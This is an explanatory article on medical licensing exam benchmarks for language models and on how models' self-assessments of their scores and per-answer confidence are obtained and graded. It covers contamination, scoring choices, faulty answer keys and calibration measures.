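# Can language models judge their own scores on medical licensing questions?

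## Licensing exams, sample questions and what it means for a model to judge its own score

Doctors must pass a medical licensing exam before they may practise. Researchers put questions from such exams to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, partly because the questions are hard for people and easy to mark. The best current models answer most of the publicly available questions correctly. It also matters to anyone who might rely on an answer whether a model can accurately judge its own performance, both over a whole test and on a single question. Here, "licensing question" means any multiple-choice question from an exam that doctors must pass to practise or to enter specialty training, and any question in the style of one.

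### The exam and its pass mark

Most of this research uses the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which the Federation of State Medical Boards and the National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME) sponsor jointly. State medical boards consult the results when they decide whom to license. USMLE's *2027 Bulletin of Information* (2026) describes three parts, called Steps. Step 1 covers the sciences that underlie medicine, with about 280 multiple-choice questions in one day. Step 2 Clinical Knowledge (Step 2 CK) has about 316 questions and tests whether candidates can apply medical knowledge to patient care while supervised. Step 3, open only to people who have passed the first two, tests whether they can practice without supervision. It has about 412 multiple-choice questions over two days, plus 13 or 14 computer simulations in which the candidate manages a case. Several hundred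 volunteers, mostly medical teachers and clinicians, write and revise the material each year, and at least two committees review every question.

Candidates typically need to answer about 60% of questions correctly to pass. USMLE's *Scores & Transcripts* notes that the exact share varies by Step and between versions of the same Step, because the official pass mark is set on a different scale. Statisticians adjust raw results for difficulty and convert them into a three-digit score. USMLE's *Examination Results and Scoring* gives the current minimum as 218 for Step 2 CK and 200 for Step 3, while Step 1 candidates learn only whether they passed.

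The 60% figure is also a low standard. In *Examining ChatGPT Performance on USMLE Sample Items and Implications for Assessment*, Yaneva, Baldwin and colleagues (2023), a team of NBME staff, point out that first-time candidates from accredited US medical schools average about two standard deviations above the passing standard. A model that "passes" at 60% scores well below a typical new doctor on the same questions.

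A licensing question usually opens with a short patient history and ends with a choice among lettered options. Here is an invented one, on the pattern of an example in USMLE's *Step 1 Sample Test Questions* (2026):

> A 61-year-old man with slowly worsening kidney failure has felt tired for four months. He is not on dialysis. His haemoglobin is low, and under the microscope his red blood cells look normal in size and colour. What is the most likely cause of his anaemia?
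>
> (A) Antibodies against his red cells
> (B) Bleeding from the bowel
> (C) Lack of erythropoietin
> (D) Lack of vitamin B12
> (E) Leukaemia

The answer is C. Damaged kidneys make too little erythropoietin, the hormone that stimulates bone marrow to produce red cells. Option B is plausible because people with kidney failure do bleed, but candidates must pick the single best answer, and other options may be partly right. A blank counts as wrong, so guessing can only help, and a blind guess among five options has a one in five chance of being right.

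### Where the test questions come from

Hardly anyone outside the USMLE programme can test a model on live exam questions, because they are confidential. A candidate who reconstructs them from memory and shares them violates the programme's legal rights. Yaneva and colleagues reviewed the early claims that AI had passed the USMLE and found that none of the systems had been tested on an actual exam form. Researchers had used substitutes, which vary a good deal.

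The sample items are the questions closest to the exam. The programme posts these official practice questions free on its website, with the answers. All 377 that Yaneva and colleagues used had once appeared on live exams. But the sets are short and only loosely balanced for difficulty, and the Step 3 items were notably easier than a real Step 3 form.

NBME also sells practice tests to students. The one for Step 1, the *Comprehensive Basic Science Self-Assessment*, has four sections of 50 questions, and buyers can review every question and its explanation afterwards. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (Nori, King and colleagues, 2023) used 2,173 questions from these self-assessments. OpenEvidence (2023), a company with a medical question-answering system, complained of a $900 paywall and used only the sample items.

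Commercial question banks are another option. *In-depth analysis of ChatGPT's performance based on specific signaling words and phrases* used 2,729 questions for Step 1 alone from one such bank, AMBOSS. Scores on these questions are not interchangeable with scores on official ones. In *How Does ChatGPT Perform on the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE)?*, Gilson, Safranek and colleagues (2023) found that the ChatGPT of the time got 44% of 100 AMBOSS Step 1 questions right and 64% of 87 official ones.

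The usual benchmark, MedQA, is even further from the exam. In *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) gathered its English questions from real and mock exams available free online, then set aside a random tenth as the test split. To comply with fair-use law, they deleted one wrong option from each question, leaving four, so a random guess is right a quarter of the time. Papers often describe MedQA as "USMLE questions", which overstates its link to the exam. According to Yaneva and colleagues, it includes some official sample items, but the vast majority came from test-preparation sites. USMLE (2023) likewise traced the material to a third party with no connection to the programme.

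Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu (2022) built MedMCQA from two Indian entrance exams for postgraduate medical training, AIIMS PG and NEET PG, and from mock tests in books and on open websites. Its questions average about 13 words, compared with more than 100 in MedQA, so a typical question tests one fact, while MedQA questions describe a patient.

| Source | Number of questions | Who can see questions and answers |
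|---|---|---|
| Live USMLE forms | About 280 to 412 multiple-choice questions per Step | Candidates see the questions on exam day; answers stay secret |
| Official sample items | Just over 100 per Step | Anyone |
| Official self-assessments | 200 per Step 1 form | Anyone who pays |
| Commercial question banks | Thousands | Customers |
| MedQA, English part | 12,723, of which 1,273 form the test split | Anyone |
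| MedMCQA | 193,155 | Anyone, except for the answers to its test split |

Public access lets other people check a published score, but developers train models on text from the web, where copies of these questions sit next to their answers. Researchers call the presence of test questions in training data contamination. The cleanest way to avoid it is to use questions that appeared after a model's training cutoff, the date after which published text is absent from its training data. *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE* (Kung, Cheatham and colleagues, 2023) reports ChatGPT's results on sample items from June 2022, which could not have been in the model's training data because that data ended before 2022. Those items have now been online for more than four years. Reports of how well earlier models scored are online too, so a newer model's training data can contain the results as well as the questions.

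A claim about "the USMLE" may therefore be based only on sample questions. OpenEvidence announced in 2023 that its system was the first AI to score above 90% on the exam, but the test consisted of 325 sample items, all without images.

### How researchers test a model

To test a model, a researcher gives it a prompt (the input text) containing a question and its lettered options. A program extracts the letter the model chose and compares it with the answer key, the list of answers the benchmark counts as correct. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the two match. The key may contain mistakes, so a correct answer can be marked wrong.

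In their 2023 tests of OpenAI's GPT-4, Nori and colleagues ended each prompt with the word "Answer" and an opening bracket, so that a letter would naturally come next. They also raised the probabilities of the valid letters so much that the model would produce nothing else. Current models usually write out their reasoning before they choose. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave fourteen models the same prompt, set the randomness of the output to its minimum, and scored the choice they extracted from each response.

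Small decisions about which questions to include and how to score them can change the result a lot. Kung and colleagues reported that ChatGPT scored 55.8% on Step 1 when they excluded responses they could not classify as right or wrong, and 36.1% when they included them. Yaneva and colleagues argued that the lower figure should be compared with the pass mark because the real exam gives no credit for a missing answer, and that seems right. Researchers also differ in how they handle images. Many drop questions that depend on a picture, while Nori and colleagues kept them and sent only the text, which affected 13% of the sample items.

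ChatGPT also answers the same question inconsistently. Yaneva and colleagues gave it every sample item three times, in a new session each time. On 76 of the 377 items, about a fifth, it was right on some attempts and wrong on others. For these items, there is no fixed fact about whether the model "knows" the answer, so a self-assessment could at most get right the probability that it will answer correctly.

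### How precise an accuracy is

Any test contains only some of the questions that its writers could have set, so part of a score is luck. Suppose a model would answer a share *p* of a very large pool of questions correctly, and the test is a random draw of *n* questions from that pool. The standard error of the measured accuracy, which is the typical size of the luck, is

√( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

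About 95% of such tests would give a result within 1.96 standard errors of *p*.

If *p* = 0.95, close to the best MedQA results that Nananukul and Kejriwal obtained, then *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.0475. For the 1,273 questions in MedQA's test split, the standard error is √(0.0475/1,273), or 0.0061, which gives a margin of about plus or minus 1.2 percentage points. For the 119 questions in the current Step 1 sample booklet, the standard error is √(0.0475/119), or 0.020, and the margin is about plus or minus 3.9 points. A 95% score on 119 questions means only six errors, so the symmetrical margin is rather crude. Wilson's interval, which is more accurate for small counts, runs from about 89% to 98%.

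This limits what anyone can conclude about a self-assessment. Even a model that forecast its long-run accuracy exactly would typically miss its score on the 119 questions by about two points. If a model forecasts 92% and then scores 95% on the booklet, the result does not show that the forecast was wrong. The formula also covers only chance variation in which questions are drawn from one pool, not differences between pools. Gilson and colleagues found a 20-point gap between AMBOSS and official questions, which is nearly three standard errors and hard to attribute to chance.

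### Four things that "knowing how well it does" can mean

Before a test begins, a researcher can ask a model for a score forecast, which is its estimate of the share of questions it will answer correctly. A good forecast requires some idea of both the test's difficulty and the model's own ability. Medical students can use the NBME self-assessment, which estimates their probability of passing Step 1 from their results on 200 similar questions. A model in a new conversation has no practice result unless the researcher supplies one.

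Answer confidence is the probability that a particular answer is correct. A doctor with a single question would want this probability, because a model's average score on a thousand other questions is little help with one patient. A model's tone is a poor guide to answer confidence. Yaneva and colleagues remarked that ChatGPT in 2023 appeared equally confident whether its answer was right or wrong.

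A researcher can also ask the model to estimate its total score after the test. The model could then base its estimate on the actual questions, but experimenters often open a new session for each question, so no single session contains the whole test. They can paste the questions and answers into one session, but then the model is grading a completed test, much as it would grade someone else's. Or they can add up the model's confidence in each answer, which gives a total that the model never estimated itself.

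The remaining possibility is that a model may repeat a score from its training data, such as the 86.7% that Nori and colleagues reported for GPT-4 on the sample items. That number might be close to the model's actual score without being based on anything about the model itself. Researchers can check for this with a generic-subject control, in which they ask the same forecasting question about AI systems in general and see whether the answer changes.

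A model can succeed at one of these and fail at another. For example, a model might get 1,209 of MedQA's 1,273 test questions right, which is 95%, and attach 95% confidence to every answer. A total worked out from those confidences would be accurate, but they wouldn't help find the 64 wrong answers, because every answer has the same confidence. If the model instead attached 80% to each right answer and 70% to each wrong one, sorting by confidence would separate out all 64 errors. However, the average confidence would be 79.5%, so a total worked out from it would be more than 15 percentage points too low.

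A forecast that repeats a published score goes wrong for other reasons. The score belongs to a different model, usually an older one, and perhaps to a different set of questions. When scores were climbing fast, a model that repeated published figures would probably have underestimated its own score. Now that the best models score near 95% on MedQA, repeating a published figure could produce a forecast accurate enough to look like self-knowledge.

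## What models have scored on licensing questions, from ChatGPT to 2026

In 2020, the best system Jin and colleagues tested answered 36.7% of MedQA's English questions correctly, compared with 25% for random guessing. In 2026, the top scores on MedQA questions range from 97% to 100%. Few of the scores from the years between are directly comparable, because researchers used different questions and marking rules. Those choices have sometimes changed a score by more than a new model did.

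### ChatGPT at the pass mark

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within weeks researchers were testing it on official USMLE sample questions. Gilson and colleagues used the 15 December version and removed questions that had images or answers formatted as tables. ChatGPT correctly answered 56 of 87 Step 1 questions (64.4%) and 59 of 102 Step 2 CK questions (57.8%). InstructGPT, a slightly older OpenAI model, got just over half of each set right, and GPT-3, which was older still, did about as well as guessing.

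Gilson and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT had reached the equivalent of a passing score for a third-year medical student. They based this only on its Step 1 result, which covered 87 questions. The 95% margin of error is about ten points either way, so ChatGPT's true score could be above or below the 60% passing mark. It was clearly below that mark on questions from the commercial bank AMBOSS, where it got 44 of 100 right for Step 1 and 42 of 100 for Step 2 CK. Its AMBOSS Step 1 score was at the 30th percentile of the bank's users. It got 9 of the 14 easiest Step 1 questions right and none of the 9 hardest.

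*In-depth analysis of ChatGPT's performance based on specific signaling words and phrases* reports a higher score on the same bank, 55.8% on 2,377 text-only Step 1 questions. A score from a sample of 100 questions could easily be off by several points, but a twelve-point gap is large. An update to ChatGPT between the two tests may explain some of it.

Kung and colleagues gave ChatGPT each question in their sample in three formats: without answer options, as ordinary multiple choice, and as multiple choice with an instruction to justify the choice. Physicians marked every response as accurate, inaccurate or indeterminate. In the ordinary format, ChatGPT scored 55.8%, 59.1% and 61.3% on the three Steps if indeterminate responses are excluded, and 36.1%, 56.9% and 55.7% if they count as failures. Across all formats and both ways of counting, the Step 1 score ranges from 36.1% to 75.0%. The 75.0%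 comes from the format without options, even though that format ought to be harder. It excludes the roughly 40% of responses that the physicians could not classify, and counting them as failures lowers the score to 45.4%. The paper's claim that ChatGPT performed "at or near the passing threshold" fits the scores much better when indeterminate responses are excluded.

Kung and colleagues also tried to make sure that ChatGPT had not already seen the questions. They used items released after the model's training data ended, and searched Google for a random selection of them to check that it had indexed no answers or related content before 1 January 2022. The search was a good precaution, but their claim that the model was guaranteed to have seen none of the items is too strong. They checked only some of the items, and Google does not index everything that a developer might train on. Sample items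 are also retired exam questions, so earlier candidates could have discussed them online in their own words.

The sponsors of the USMLE stated on 13 February 2023 that there was not enough evidence to support claims that AI could pass the Step exams, but that they would not be surprised if models improved dramatically. Yaneva and colleagues, a team of exam-board staff, then tested ChatGPT on the sample items, using scoring rules that match the real exam's. It scored above 60% in every run except one of its three attempts at Step 3. The team accepted this as consistent with passing Step 1 and Step 2 CK, but not Step 3, because the Step 3 sample items are easier than the real ones and the real exam includes patient simulations that ChatGPT never attempted.

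### GPT-4 and the climb above 90%

A month after USMLE's statement, Nori and colleagues at Microsoft and OpenAI reported a large improvement. They gave GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, the same 376 sample items. When each prompt began with five other questions from the same set and their answers, GPT-4 got 86.7% right and GPT-3.5 got 58.8%. Without those examples, the scores were 84.3% and 56.9%. (The paper's introduction describes the higher pair as the scores without examples, but its own results table contradicts this.) The gap was wider on the NBME self-assessments, where GPT-4 scored 86.7% and GPT-3.5 scored 53.6%.

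A gain of 28 points on 376 questions is far too large to be due to chance, and the gains on other question sets were similar. *Pure Wisdom or Potemkin Villages?* reports that GPT-4 got 84.7% of 229 Step 3 questions from AMBOSS right, while GPT-3.5 got 56.9% of 1,840. On MedQA's four-option questions, Nori and colleagues measured 81.4% for GPT-4 and 53.6% for GPT-3.5.

Later in 2023, OpenEvidence announced a score above 90% on sample items. In *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine*, Saab, Tu and colleagues (2024) reported 91.1% on MedQA for Med-Gemini, a version of Google's Gemini that they had adapted to medicine and given access to web search.

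In August 2025, OpenEvidence (2025) announced "a perfect 100%" on the USMLE and published an explanation of every answer. OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5 scored 97% in OpenEvidence's evaluation, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence AI scores 100% on USMLE as company launches free explanation model*. Synthio Labs, another AI vendor, tried to match the perfect score and succeeded once, after more than fifty runs and over a thousand dollars of computing. Its staff then asked OpenEvidence's system one of the same questions, and it answered incorrectly. One wrong answer from a public product proves little about the research model behind the announcement, but the fifty runs matter, as the next part explains.

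### The scores of 2026

In June 2026, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, published a comparison in *Nature Medicine* of three general models and two products for clinicians. Heise's *Medicine*, a news report on the study, gives the MedQA scores: 97.4% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 94.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, 90.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, 89.6% for OpenEvidence and 88.4% for UpToDate's AI.

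*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that the study used 500 questions, so those percentages amount to 13, 29, 49, 52 and 58 wrong answers. Gemini's lead of 16 questions over GPT-5.2 is too large to be due to chance in which questions were asked. Claude's lead of three over OpenEvidence could be due to chance, so it is not a sound basis for ranking those two systems.

OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, arguing that the general models had probably been trained on MedQA's answers, a concern the peer reviewers had also raised. It also alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest. Oermann stood by the study and said the team had disclosed its relevant interests. Spichak also reports that in a later preprint, OpenEvidence outperformed the general models, but the company had helped develop that study's data collection and paid the physicians who assessed the answers.

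In September 2026 OpenEvidence reported a perfect MedQA score, 660 out of 660, for Darwin, a model it offers to research partners (Healthtech Analytics, *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*). In the company's own tests of competitors, Claude Fable 5 scored 99.7% (two wrong answers), Gemini 3.7 Flash 99.2% (five) and GPT-5.6 Sol 99.1% (six). A two-question difference is no evidence that Darwin is better than Claude Fable 5 at this task. Even with no errors in 660 questions, Darwin's long-run error rate could be as high as about 0.45%, the one-sided 95% limit.

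| Model | Questions | Conditions | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (December 2022) | 87 Step 1 sample items | No images or tables | 64.4% | Gilson and colleagues |
| ChatGPT (December 2022) | Step 1 sample items | No images; unclear responses left out, or counted as failures | 55.8% or 36.1% | Kung and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5 | 376 sample items | Five solved examples; text only | 58.8% | Nori and colleagues |
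| GPT-4 | Same 376 items | Same | 86.7% | Nori and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | MedQA, four options | Five solved examples | 81.4% | Nori and colleagues |
| Med-Gemini (2024) | MedQA test split | Web search | 91.1% | Saab and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 500 MedQA questions | AI models as graders | 97.4% | Heise |
| Claude Fable 5 | 660 MedQA questions | Run by OpenEvidence | 99.7% | Healthtech Analytics |
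| Darwin | Same 660 questions | Run by its developer | 100% | Healthtech Analytics |

Nananukul and Kejriwal's best results, near 95% on MedQA, fall within the range of the June figures. Better models could explain the rise from at most 97.4% to above 99% within one summer, but the set of 660 questions is only about half the size of MedQA's test split, and the choice of questions may also have raised the scores.

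### What moves the number

The 2023 results on GPT-4 are old, but they are useful for judging how much a reporting choice changes a score, because Nori and colleagues varied one condition at a time. Five solved examples added 2.4 points on the sample items and 2.5 points on four-option MedQA. The choice of examples hardly mattered, since GPT-4 scored 82.3% on MedQA with examples that clinicians had picked by hand and 81.4% with random ones. Asking it to reason step by step did not help. Restoring the fifth option, which MedQA's makers had deleted, lowered the score by between three and four points.

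The largest effect came from a part of training that is left out of most test reports. Before release, OpenAI trains a model further to follow instructions and avoid harmful output. Nori and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4 from before that step, and it scored 86.1% on four-option MedQA, almost five points above the public version. A laboratory that reports a score for an internal model may therefore be reporting the score of a model its customers can't use.

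Repeated sampling can raise scores further. A researcher randomly samples many answers to each question and keeps the most common one. This corrects occasional slips on questions where the model favours the right answer, but it also selects a wrong answer more consistently when the model favours that one. Nori and colleagues cite earlier work in which Codex, an OpenAI model from before ChatGPT, scored 60.2% on MedQA by a vote over 100 reasoned answers. The closely related InstructGPT scored 46.0% with one direct answer. The 14-point gap can't all be attributed to voting, because the models differ and only Codex wrote out its reasoning.

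Voting is a legitimate method if the report mentions it. Picking the best of many runs is something else. Suppose a system always answers 320 of 325 questions correctly and is right half the time on the other five. Its average score is 99.2%. A perfect run requires five lucky coin tosses, which happens once in 32 runs, so in fifty runs the chance of at least one perfect score is

1 − (31/32)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.80

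A developer who reports that run misleads readers about the system, even if the report is accurate. The same problem arises with only three attempts per question. ChatGPT's score in the study by Yaneva and colleagues would have been 20 points higher if they had counted every item it got right at least once than if they had counted only those it got right all three times.

Models can score higher when they can search the web. Med-Gemini generated several lines of reasoning for each question and, when their answers disagreed strongly, wrote search queries, read the results and tried again. Saab and colleagues found that successive rounds of this raised accuracy from 87.2% to 91.1%. The higher figure measures the model together with the web, which contains copies of the questions. A hint in the prompt can raise scores even more. When Gilson and colleagues added the tip that AMBOSS offers to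 students who are stuck, ChatGPT's score on Step 1 questions rose from 44% to 56%.

Most groups dropped image questions. If Nori and colleagues had done the same, GPT-4 would have scored 87.8% instead of 86.7%. OpenEvidence dropped them in 2023 and compared its score with GPT-4's in its announcement. A one-point difference is small compared with the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but it is a substantial part of the gap between 88% and "over 90%".

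How answers were graded is harder to see from outside. Nori and colleagues forced the model to output a single letter, so there was nothing to interpret. Kung and colleagues had physicians read free text, and in the ordinary multiple-choice format the physicians could not classify about 35% of the Step 1 responses. Oermann and colleagues used a panel of three AI models as graders. For questions with lettered options, this should be nearly as reliable as matching letters if the system gives a single option. But products for clinicians tend to produce a discussion with references, and the grader then has to decide which option it supports.

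Papers and press releases have also used "the USMLE" to mean several different question sets: the free sample items, the paid self-assessments, commercial question banks and MedQA. The reported size of even a single set can vary. Kung and colleagues state that they used 350 items, but their counts for the three Steps add up to 343. OpenEvidence says it used exactly the same questions, but counts 325.

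There is also no agreement on whether the self-assessments or the sample items are harder. OpenEvidence argued that the self-assessments were easier, because GPT-4 scored about two points higher on them when image questions were excluded. But GPT-3.5 scored five points lower on the self-assessments than on the sample items when all questions were included. The easier set may differ between models, so no fixed correction can convert scores between the two sets.

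### Wrong answer keys and the ceiling they set

All these scores measure agreement with an answer key. The people who run the exam supply the key for official sample items, but researchers can make mistakes when copying it. OpenEvidence found and fixed one recording error in the Step 3 spreadsheet that Kung and colleagues published. MedQA's key is less authoritative because most of its questions came from test-preparation sites.

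Saab and colleagues had at least three US physicians review every question in MedQA's test split. The physicians answered each question, judged the official answer and flagged missing information. The researchers then used these judgements to simulate committees of three, and counted a question as faulty when a committee unanimously judged it so. On average, 3.8% of questions lacked information needed to answer them, such as a figure or a laboratory result. A further 2.9% probably had a wrong official answer, and 0.7% had more than one correct answer. Together these make up 7.4% of the test split, or about 94 of 1,273 questions.

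The wrong keys put a cap on what medical knowledge alone can achieve. Let *w* be the share of questions with a wrong key, *a* the model's accuracy on the remaining questions, and *m* the share of wrongly keyed questions on which the model happens to choose the same wrong option as the key. Then

score = (1 − *w*)*a* + *wm*

A model with perfect medical knowledge has *a* = 1 and *m* = 0, so with *w* = 0.029 it scores 97.1%. If it also had to guess at random among four options when a question lacked information, and between two when a question was ambiguous, it would score about 94%. This figure is pessimistic because the rest of the question usually rules out some options.

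To score 100% on the same questions, a model needs *a* = 1 and *m* = 1. It must choose the key's wrong answer every time the key is wrong, so its medical accuracy is 97.1%. A model that answers every question correctly gets a lower score, so near the top of the scale, a higher score on uncorrected MedQA can mean lower medical accuracy.

Models do agree with faulty keys surprisingly often. When Saab and colleagues removed the faulty questions, Med-Gemini's accuracy rose only from 91.1% to 91.8%. If *x* is the percentage of the removed questions on which it had matched the key, then

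0.926 × 91.8 + 0.074*x* = 91.1

which gives *x* ≈ 82. Suppose it matched the key on every question with missing information or several correct answers. It must still have matched about half of the wrong keys. It may have learned those keys from copies online. Some may also reflect older medical advice that the model had absorbed from the same period, and in a few cases the key may be defensible and the physicians mistaken. The review's count depends on how much agreement one demands: under a majority rule in place of unanimity, the researchers would have discarded up to 20.9% of the questions.

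At a 2.9% error rate, about 19 of Darwin's 660 questions would have wrong answer keys. The chance that 660 randomly picked questions contain none is 0.971⁶⁶⁰, or roughly four in a billion. So if the review's estimate is about right, either someone removed or corrected the bad questions before the test, or Darwin gave the same wrong answer as the key on all of them. If the set did contain 19 wrong keys, Claude Fable 5 must have matched at least 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol at least 13.

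Corrected or filtered questions seem the more natural explanation for four models scoring above 99%, but memorised answer keys would produce the same pattern. Healthtech Analytics does not explain how OpenEvidence arrived at 660 questions. If OpenEvidence did correct or filter the questions, its 100% means that every answer was medically correct, but the score can't be compared with Gemini 3.1 Pro's 97.4% from June. Gemini made 13 errors on 500 questions, of which about 14 or 15 would be expected to have wrong keys. A model with perfect medical knowledge would typically get that score, but so would a weaker model that had learned some of the wrong keys.

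The same problem affects score forecasts. If a model with perfect medical knowledge forecast a score of 100% on the original MedQA test split, that forecast would be about three percentage points too high.

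## How a model's self-assessment is obtained and graded

A score forecast is one kind of self-assessment. Researchers also ask a model for its confidence after each answer, read a probability from its internal calculations, or ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. These methods can give different numbers for the same model and question. They also require different levels of access to the model, and researchers often choose a method based on the access they have.

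### Asking before the answer

The earliest point to ask is before the model has seen a single question. For the current Step 1 sample booklet, the prompt could be:

> You are about to take a test of 119 multiple-choice questions from the USMLE Step 1 sample booklet. What percentage will you answer correctly? Reply with a whole number.

Anyone with a chat window can ask a model to forecast its score on a test, but one test gives only one forecast and one score, so the forecast can be graded only by the difference between them. Finding out whether forecasts rise and fall with scores requires many tests of varying difficulty. The model's forecast may also be a published score it learned in training.

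A researcher can instead show the model one question and ask how likely it is to get it right, without letting it answer. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tried asking "With what confidence could you answer this question?", with replies in steps of ten from 0% to 100%. Early experiments brought no major gains, and they moved on to another method. Current reasoning models write out their working before they reply, so they can solve the question before giving a number, which is then no longer a forecast.

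### Asking after the answer

Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, asked nine models for a letter and a confidence in the same reply. For the question about the man with kidney failure and anaemia, a prompt of this type would end:

> Choose one option. Then give a number from 0 to 100 for how sure you are that it is correct. Use the form "Option: [letter]. Sure: [number]."

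A reply of C and 95 becomes an answer confidence of 0.95.

*Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) used two prompts. The first had the model answer and explain its choice, and the second repeated the question with that answer and requested a score. The second prompt tells the model to "rate the uncertainty" of the answer on a scale where 100 means "definitely certain", so a model that followed it literally could give a low score to an answer with little uncertainty. *Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2025) took its prompt from the same earlier study that this paper drew on. Kadavath and colleagues point out that a model in the second step has no sure way to tell its own answer from one that somebody else supplied, so it may be grading the answer much as it would grade someone else's.

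In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023), Xiong, Hu and colleagues tested several variations on the models of that time. They moved the second step into a separate chat session, asked for several guesses with a probability for each, or asked for a confidence in every reasoning step and multiplied the results. With five steps at 95%, for example, the overall confidence is 0.95⁵, or 77%. No variation was best across all models and question sets.

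Asking a model to state its confidence as a number works with any commercial model, because it needs only text. The best-known weakness of this method is that the numbers hardly vary. Xiong and colleagues found them mostly between 80 and 100, in multiples of five, and Bentegeac and colleagues saw the same pattern on MedQA with models from 2024.

Newer models still give the same few confidence scores most of the time. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested six models on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most common scores made up between 78% and 92% of its replies. GPT-5.2 gave a score of 95 on 42% of questions and answered 85% of those correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a score of 100 on 68% of questions and answered 79% of those correctly.

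Changing the scale helps only a little. A scale from 0 to 20 made the confidence ratings slightly more informative for every model Dai and Wang tested. When they raised the bottom of the scale to 60, the ratings stayed bunched near the top. On a scale from 3 to 38, one small model gave numbers well outside the range in 21% of its replies. This looks more like a tendency to produce certain round numbers than a fine judgement that the scale failed to capture.

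*Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) recommends checking whether a model's stated confidence carries any information about individual questions before computing calibration, which seems sensible for larger models too. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) suggests that stated confidence may track whether the model would commit to an answer more closely than whether the answer is right. The pattern also appeared in four reasoning models. High stated confidence would then be a better guide to what the model will do than to whether a doctor should believe its answer.

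### Reading the probability of the chosen letter

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each point it computes a score *z* for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

*T* is the temperature. A higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly over the tokens.

Suppose the anaemia question ends with the words "The correct answer is:". The next token should be a letter, and the model might assign probabilities of 0.90 to C, 0.05 to D, 0.03 to B and 0.01 each to A and E. The answer confidence is then 0.90, and the model doesn't have to state a number.

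Reading the probability a model assigns to its answer letter requires a developer that releases token probabilities, or a model whose weights anyone can download. Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini in 2024 because they lacked this access. On MedQA, where they could compare the two measures, the letter's probability separated right answers from wrong ones better than the model's stated confidence did, in every model.

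The probabilities can still be far too high. Kadavath and colleagues found that Anthropic's 2022 base models were well calibrated on lettered questions, but that further training on human feedback, which makes a chatbot helpful, made their calibration worse. Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this. When a question has only two options, this change lowers a probability of 99% to 86%, without changing how the answers rank by confidence.

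Token probability is harder to use as a measure of confidence for reasoning models. Once a model has written a page of working that ends in "so the answer is C", the next letter is almost certain to be C, however doubtful the working was. This probably explains why *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* found that stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better than token probability did in four of seven comparisons on reasoning models.

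Another method uses the probability that a model assigns to a judgement about an answer. Kadavath and colleagues showed a model a question and a proposed answer, offered the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and took the probability of A, which they call P(True). Without worked examples, P(True) tended to be near 50% and was poorly calibrated. It improved when the prompt also included five answers the model had produced to the same question for comparison.

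### Asking repeatedly and counting agreement

Repeated sampling, which can raise a model's score, also yields a confidence. It is the share of *K* separate runs that gave the most common answer:

agreement = (number of runs that gave the most common answer) / *K*

If ten runs on the anaemia question give C eight times, B once and D once, the agreement is 80%. Testoni and Calixto used a related measure, semantic entropy, which also depends on how the other answers are distributed. If *p*ⱼ is the share of runs that chose option *j*, the entropy is −Σ *p*ⱼ ln *p*ⱼ. It is 0 when all runs agree and 0.64 in this example. If the other two runs had both chosen D, it would be 0.50, because the answers would be split between two options instead of three. Testoni and Calixto also shuffled the options in each run so that a preference for a particular letter would not be counted as agreement.

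Counting agreement needs only the model's text output, but it takes *K* times as much compute as a single run, and a reasoning model has to work through the question again in every run. It also needs some randomness, since a model at temperature zero gives nearly the same reply each time.

Estimating a model's confidence from the entropy of its repeated answers fails mainly on errors that the model makes consistently. Wu, Yu and Zhou (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation of Large Language Models in Medical Question Answering*, note that a model can fabricate medical facts with high confidence, so that its answers agree and the entropy is misleadingly low. A model that learned a wrong answer from an old textbook or a faulty answer key could well repeat it ten times out of ten.

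Agreement is also imprecise near the top of the scale. If a model answers a question correctly 95% of the time, ten runs will all be correct with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Ten runs therefore often fail to distinguish such a question from one the model always gets right.

### Four grades

Let *c*ᵢ be the confidence in answer *i*, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let *y*ᵢ be 1 if the answer matches the key and 0 if it doesn't. The simplest grade for a test of *n* questions is the bias, which is mean confidence minus accuracy:

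bias = (1/*n*) Σ *c*ᵢ − (1/*n*) Σ *y*ᵢ

A positive bias means the model is overconfident on average. Overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out, so a model that is too sure of half its answers and not sure enough of the rest can have a bias of zero.

Calibration is stricter. Of the answers with 80% confidence, 80% should be right, and likewise at every other level. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures departures from this. A program sorts the answers into groups, or bins, with similar confidence, finds the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

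ECE = Σₖ (*n*ₖ/*n*) × |accₖ − confₖ|

Here *n*ₖ is the number of answers in bin *k*, and accₖ and confₖ are their accuracy and mean confidence. A model that gives every answer 90% confidence and gets them all right has an ECE of 0.10 but makes no errors. Boie and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they write that an ECE of 0.10 translates into confidently wrong recommendations in at least one in ten decisions.

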